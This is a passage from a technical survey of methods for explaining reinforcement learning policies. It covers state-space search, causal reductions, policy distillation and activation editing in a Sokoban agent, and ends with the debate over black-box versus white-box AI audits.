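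| Shapley values for the return | Simulator | None | Many episodes per score | How much the results depend on observing a feature |
| Disturbing the actions (causal reduction) | Simulator | None | Ten million episodes per policy in published tests | Which changes in behaviour raise or lower the return |
| Plain gradient | Gradients | Differentiable network | One backward pass | The effect of a tiny change in the input |
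| Grad-CAM | Internals | Convolutional layers | One backward pass | Which image regions support the action |
| Attention map | Internals | Attention layer | Almost none | Where a layer takes its information from |
| Editing activations | Internals | None | Training small classifiers, then new runs | Whether something the network represents affects behaviour |
| Information bottleneck | Retraining | A bottleneck in the new policy | A full training run | How few bits a new policy can manage with |

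Methods that need more access don't necessarily need more computing. Counting log records and reading off attention weights both take almost no computing, although they need very different access. The simulator methods take much more, because they have to run whole episodes.

More access doesn't help with every question. For example, someone who can read a driving agent's weights still needs a simulator to find out whether the car would have crashed. None of these methods reveals what the agent is trying to achieve or why training produced this policy. In the surveys that Rachum and colleagues pooled, only 3 papers dealt with an agent's objectives and 17 with its learning.

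Two levels of access sometimes support the same kind of statement but take very different amounts of time. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared four ways of producing counterfactuals for a policy that moves bicycles between docking stations. One trained a generator on recorded data for about 16 hours and then produced each counterfactual in under a millisecond. The other three searched a simulator, which required no training but took 35 to 191 seconds per counterfactual. The generator therefore takes less total time after a few hundred explanations, or well over a thousand if the alternative is the fastest search. But 18% of its counterfactuals broke basic constraints, such as the rule that a station can't hold more bicycles than its capacity, while none from the simulator searches did.

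### Searching every nearby state

With enough queries, a person can sometimes establish facts about a policy instead of estimating them. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes a method for deterministic policies whose input is a list of discrete variables. Starting from one decision, the method finds the robustness region, the connected set of similar states in which the policy takes the same action. It also finds the minimal counterfactuals, the nearest states in which the policy acts differently.

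The method measures how far apart two states are by

$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in N} |x_j - x'_j| + \sum_{j \in C} \mathbb{1}(x_j \neq x'_j)$$

where $N$ contains the numerical variables, such as a position on a grid, and $C$ the categorical ones, such as the colour of a light. A categorical variable adds 1 if it differs and 0 if it doesn't. Two states are neighbours if their distance is 1. The search then works outwards:

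1. It queries the policy in the starting state and notes the action.
2. It queries all the neighbours of that state.
3. If a neighbour gives the same action, the search adds it to the region and goes on to its neighbours. If the action differs, it records a counterfactual and goes no further in that direction.
4. When no neighbours are left to query, the region is complete, and the closest recorded counterfactuals are the smallest changes that alter the action.

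Policy A brakes for an obstacle or a red light. When both are present, the car brakes, and it still brakes in the two neighbouring states, where only the obstacle is removed or only the light turns green. It drives on in the one remaining state, a clear road with a green light. These four queries prove that the braking region has three states and that, when both signals are present, both must change before the car stops braking. Methods that hide one feature at a time make only the first three queries and give both signals a score of 0.

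For policy B, which ignores the light, the region has two states, an obstacle with a red light and an obstacle with a green light. Removing the obstacle is enough to change the action.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on a taxi game with 500 states, using a DQN agent at three stages of training. In one state, the taxi was at the passenger's location and should have picked the passenger up. The untrained agent drove into a wall instead, and its region had 9 states. Halfway through training and at the end, the agent picked the passenger up, and its region had 3 states that differed only in the destination, which has no bearing on whether to let the passenger in. In another state, the taxi still had to reach the passenger. The half-trained agent drove the wrong way, and any single change to the state altered its action. The fully trained agent drove the right way, and its region had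 125 states.

Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that with training, regions shrink for actions that need precision and grow for ordinary navigation. This is plausible, but their evidence is one state of each kind. They also interpret a region of two states in a small maze-like game as a sign that the agent lacks confidence. That seems hasty, because a small region was a sign of competence in the taxi's pickup, and even a perfect navigator has to turn somewhere, so its decisions next to the turning point will have small regions. An engineer has to look at what the agent does on the other side of a region's boundary to tell whether the boundary is sensible or a fault.

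The results are exact only relative to the chosen variables. Suppose a car brakes when the gap to the car in front is 10 metres but would drive on if it were 15. The smallest change to the gap that would make it drive on is 5 steps if the gap is measured in metres, but 1 step if it is measured in units of 5 metres, the same as a change in the colour of the light. The search also counts states that can't occur, such as 96 of the 500 in the taxi game.

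The main limit is the number of states, because the search queries every state in the region and on its border. If the highway simulator's 25 inputs could each take only two values, there would still be more than 33 million states. Elashkin and Grumberg therefore offer a shorter version that stops once it has found all the nearest counterfactuals. This version can need more queries for more stable decisions, which change only when more inputs do. With 25 two-valued inputs, it takes at most 326 queries if two inputs have to change, but up to 68,406 if five do.

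### Disturbing the actions

Queries show what a policy does but not whether it was a good idea. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, investigate why a policy succeeds or fails by disturbing its actions in a simulator. At each time step the policy chooses an action $A_t$, and the simulator carries out $A_t + \delta A_t$ instead, where $\delta A_t$ is a small random nudge. The researchers then fit a much simpler causal model of the outcome:

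$$Z = \tau(\text{states and actions}), \qquad J = \omega(\text{nudges}), \qquad Y = \alpha Z + \text{constant} + \text{noise}$$

Here $Y$ is the total reward. The function $\tau$ condenses an episode into one number $Z$, and $\omega$ condenses all the nudges into a single shift $J$ in that number. Training adjusts both functions until the simple model responds to nudges much as the simulator does. The function $\tau$ is a sum of separate curves, one for each variable at each time step, so it can be drawn as a heat map. For a car, $\omega$ might show that braking harder two seconds before a junction raises the total reward, while braking harder at the junction makes no difference.

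They applied this to two policies that swing a pendulum upright. The first did better when it swung clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. For the second, $\omega$ indicated that more torque in one direction would help, mainly towards the end of the nudged period. Recordings showed that this was because the policy often let the pendulum tip over at the top and then swung it all the way round again. In simulated table tennis, the map associated low rewards with swinging the robot's arm forward too early. It also marked balls near the outer edge of the table as difficult, which matched the positions of 400 missed balls.

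Only actions are nudged, so claims about actions have the best support. The model's information about the ball comes from natural variation between shots. Relying on natural variation is less of a problem when the variation is random, as with the pendulum's starting position, but it would be a serious problem on policy B's road, where the obstacle and the red light always appear together. Nudging the brakes could show that braking prevents collisions, but it wouldn't separate the obstacle from the light, so $\tau$ could assign credit to either.

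Under strong assumptions, Kekić and colleagues prove that only one such model fits, apart from differences in scale and starting point. They assume that noise adds to each variable, that an exact fit exists, and that the fit holds for every possible combination of nudges. In practice, the nudges have to stay small because large ones ruin the behaviour under study. The researchers suspect that many models would fit equally well if the nudges left out part of the possible range.

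Recording the data also takes considerable computation. The experiments used 10 million recorded episodes for each policy. For a pendulum policy, this comes to 2 billion time steps, compared with the 1 million needed to train it. The table tennis recordings took about 3,400 hours of processor time.

### Copying the policy into a readable rule

Distillation trains a simple model, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum, to imitate the policy. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, needs only logs because it fits the model to recorded observations and actions. Researchers usually measure success by fidelity, which Qian and Zhao define as the share of states in which the copy and the original take the same action.

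A copy can have high fidelity and still be wrong where it matters. Suppose a car meets an obstacle in 1% of its decisions, brakes for it and otherwise drives on. Driving on with an obstacle ahead costs 10 points more than braking, and braking on a clear road costs 0.1 points more than driving on. Here are two very bad copies:

| Copy | Same action as the original | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|
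| Always drives on | 99% | 0.100 |
| Always brakes | 1% | 0.099 |

Judged by fidelity, the first copy looks almost perfect and the second looks useless, although they lose about the same amount. The first copy also does not show the most important fact about the policy. Real data can be even more lopsided. *ReShap* leaves one type of model out of its tests of readable copies for an agent in two Atari games, because the recordings contained fewer than two distinct actions. A rule that always chose the recorded action would have perfect fidelity on those recordings.

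One remedy is to use several simple models. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, warn that a single model may imitate the original well on average but perform poorly in more dynamic situations. They divide the states into regions and fit a separate linear rule to each. Their copies matched or slightly outperformed the originals in two simple tasks, though a copy that outperforms the original must differ from it somewhere. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) also divides the states into regions, and uses the agent's value function to measure how much worse the copy's actions are, as in the right-hand column above.

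Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, use such values to train the copy. Their example is a trading agent. Most of the time prices barely move, and it hardly matters whether the agent buys, but at a few moments most of the profit is at stake. In essence, they choose the copy $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) \;-\; \eta \sum_a \big(\pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \pi_E(a \mid s)\big)^2\Big]$$

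where $\pi_E$ is the original policy and $A(s,a)$ is the action's advantage over the policy's average. The second term rewards imitation everywhere, and $\eta$ sets its weight. The first makes some mistakes more expensive than others. In the car example, driving into the obstacle would cost a hundred times as much as braking needlessly.

The method works from a fixed set of recorded episodes, but each record must include the agent's estimated value for every available action. An ordinary log doesn't contain these estimates, so a crash investigator who has only recorded observations and actions couldn't use the method.

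In a pole-balancing task, the copies that used advantages earned more reward on average than those trained by imitation alone, and their results varied less. The task suited the method, though, because plain imitation penalises a copy for choosing a different action with the same effect. The agent had 100 numbered actions, and a sine function turned the numbers into forces, so different actions could produce the same force. In a second task, a car climbing out of a valley, imitation alone was enough. In the trading task, the copy revealed a simple strategy of buying when the quantity that traders are offering to buy at the best price is larger than the quantity on sale, and betting on a fall when it is smaller.

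Dispoto and colleagues compare returns and don't count disagreements in rare states, so their tests support the trading argument only indirectly. Taking the weights from the policy's own value estimates is also risky. If a policy drives through red lights because its estimates understate the danger, those states will get low weights, and the copy's errors there will count for little in training.

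Researchers who can query a policy can correct a copy of it when the copy makes mistakes. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* uses the DAgger algorithm to train a decision tree this way. The copy acts in the environment, and the original policy supplies the right action for the states the copy reaches. This prevents small errors from building up as the copy drifts into states that the original never visited. DAgger wouldn't help with policy B, because no driver on that road meets a red light without an obstacle.

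### Editing what the network represents

With access to a network's internals, a researcher can also find where the network represents something, change that representation and see whether the behaviour changes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can get stuck permanently, so planning ahead helps.

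Earlier work had shown that such agents solve more puzzles if they have to wait a few steps before moving. That looks like planning, but a set of learned habits might produce the same effect. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for a plan inside the network. The agent's memory has an 8 by 8 grid of cells, one for each square of the board, with 32 numbers per cell in each of three layers. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that compute a score for each possible answer $k$ from the numbers $g$ in one cell:

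$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

One probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off a given square, or that it never would. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes trained on the visible board, so the agent's memory contained information about future moves that a simple classifier couldn't extract from the board.

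To test whether the agent acts on this information, the researchers added the probe's own vector to the memory:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the "never" vector along the short route and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

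| Layer edited | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the control, random vectors also diverted the agent in about 30% of cases in most columns, with large differences between repeats, so the 56.2% in the first row is less impressive than it would look alone. The other results leave little doubt that these representations steer the agent. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probes also decoded a new plan along the long route after the researchers edited only its first square.

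Queries could not have shown that the agent had settled on its route beforehand. Someone with a simulator could let the agent play on, but would see only where it goes.

The agent's method of planning is less certain. Bush and colleagues think it searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, but they inferred this from looking at examples. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a similar network and found that particular channels of its memory store the planned moves, and that its filters extend these paths from both ends. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can replace it. The two papers share a researcher, so they aren't fully independent, but they reach the same description using different methods.

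Editing can also mislead if the probe detects the wrong signal. If an engineer uses policy B's logs to train a probe for red lights, the probe may pick up the network's representation of obstacles instead. Adding the probe's vector would make the car brake, and the engineer would conclude that the policy responds to red lights. To avoid this, the engineer needs training examples in which red lights and obstacles appear separately, as with queries.

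### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need more than queries. Their first reason is that a system has too many possible inputs to test. A finite number of queries can reveal a fault but can't rule one out without further assumptions. STACHE avoids this problem only because the states can all be listed. Auditors also choose the queries, so they may miss failures they didn't anticipate. A developer who knows the tests can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

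With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the system fail, which is more efficient than guessing. They can also trace a fault to part of the network, or retrain the system slightly to check for dormant harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access, meaning documents, training data and internal test results. If a company's records showed that its training data never included a red light on an empty road, an auditor of policy B would know to test that situation first.

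Casper and colleagues are less convincing about explanations. They say that black-box methods often fail to identify which features caused a decision, and that white-box access helps by allowing gradient-based methods. But a gradient can give no importance to either of policy A's signals, even though four queries are enough to show how the policy depends on them. Their better argument is that understanding the whole mechanism could provide evidence that a failure won't happen at all. They acknowledge that this is an open problem for large systems, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe even their account of the Sokoban network as partial.

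*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives practical reasons for auditing a system through queries alone. The auditor doesn't need the company's trade secrets, can use the same test on competing products, and can repeat it after the company changes its network. The test can also cover situations that haven't happened yet. It is cheaper than the alternatives, and its results are definitely facts about the system itself.

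One proposal is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test. Suppose the law presumes that a car fails to stop for at least 1% of red lights until its maker proves otherwise. An auditor tries 299 randomly chosen red-light situations, and the car stops every time. A car with a 1% failure rate would do this just under 5% of the time, so the result would be enough to reject the presumption at the usual 5% threshold. The same test would almost certainly miss a fault that appears in one situation in a million, but a deliberate search with gradients might find it.

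The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur call black-box access a minimum and accept that it can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. But they think auditors often don't need access to the whole learning process, while Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes justify closer scrutiny.

Companies object that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that doesn't release the weights, or work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors and nuclear inspectors do. A car company could offer access to its simulator on the same terms, and an auditor studying a driving policy may find the simulator more useful than the weights.
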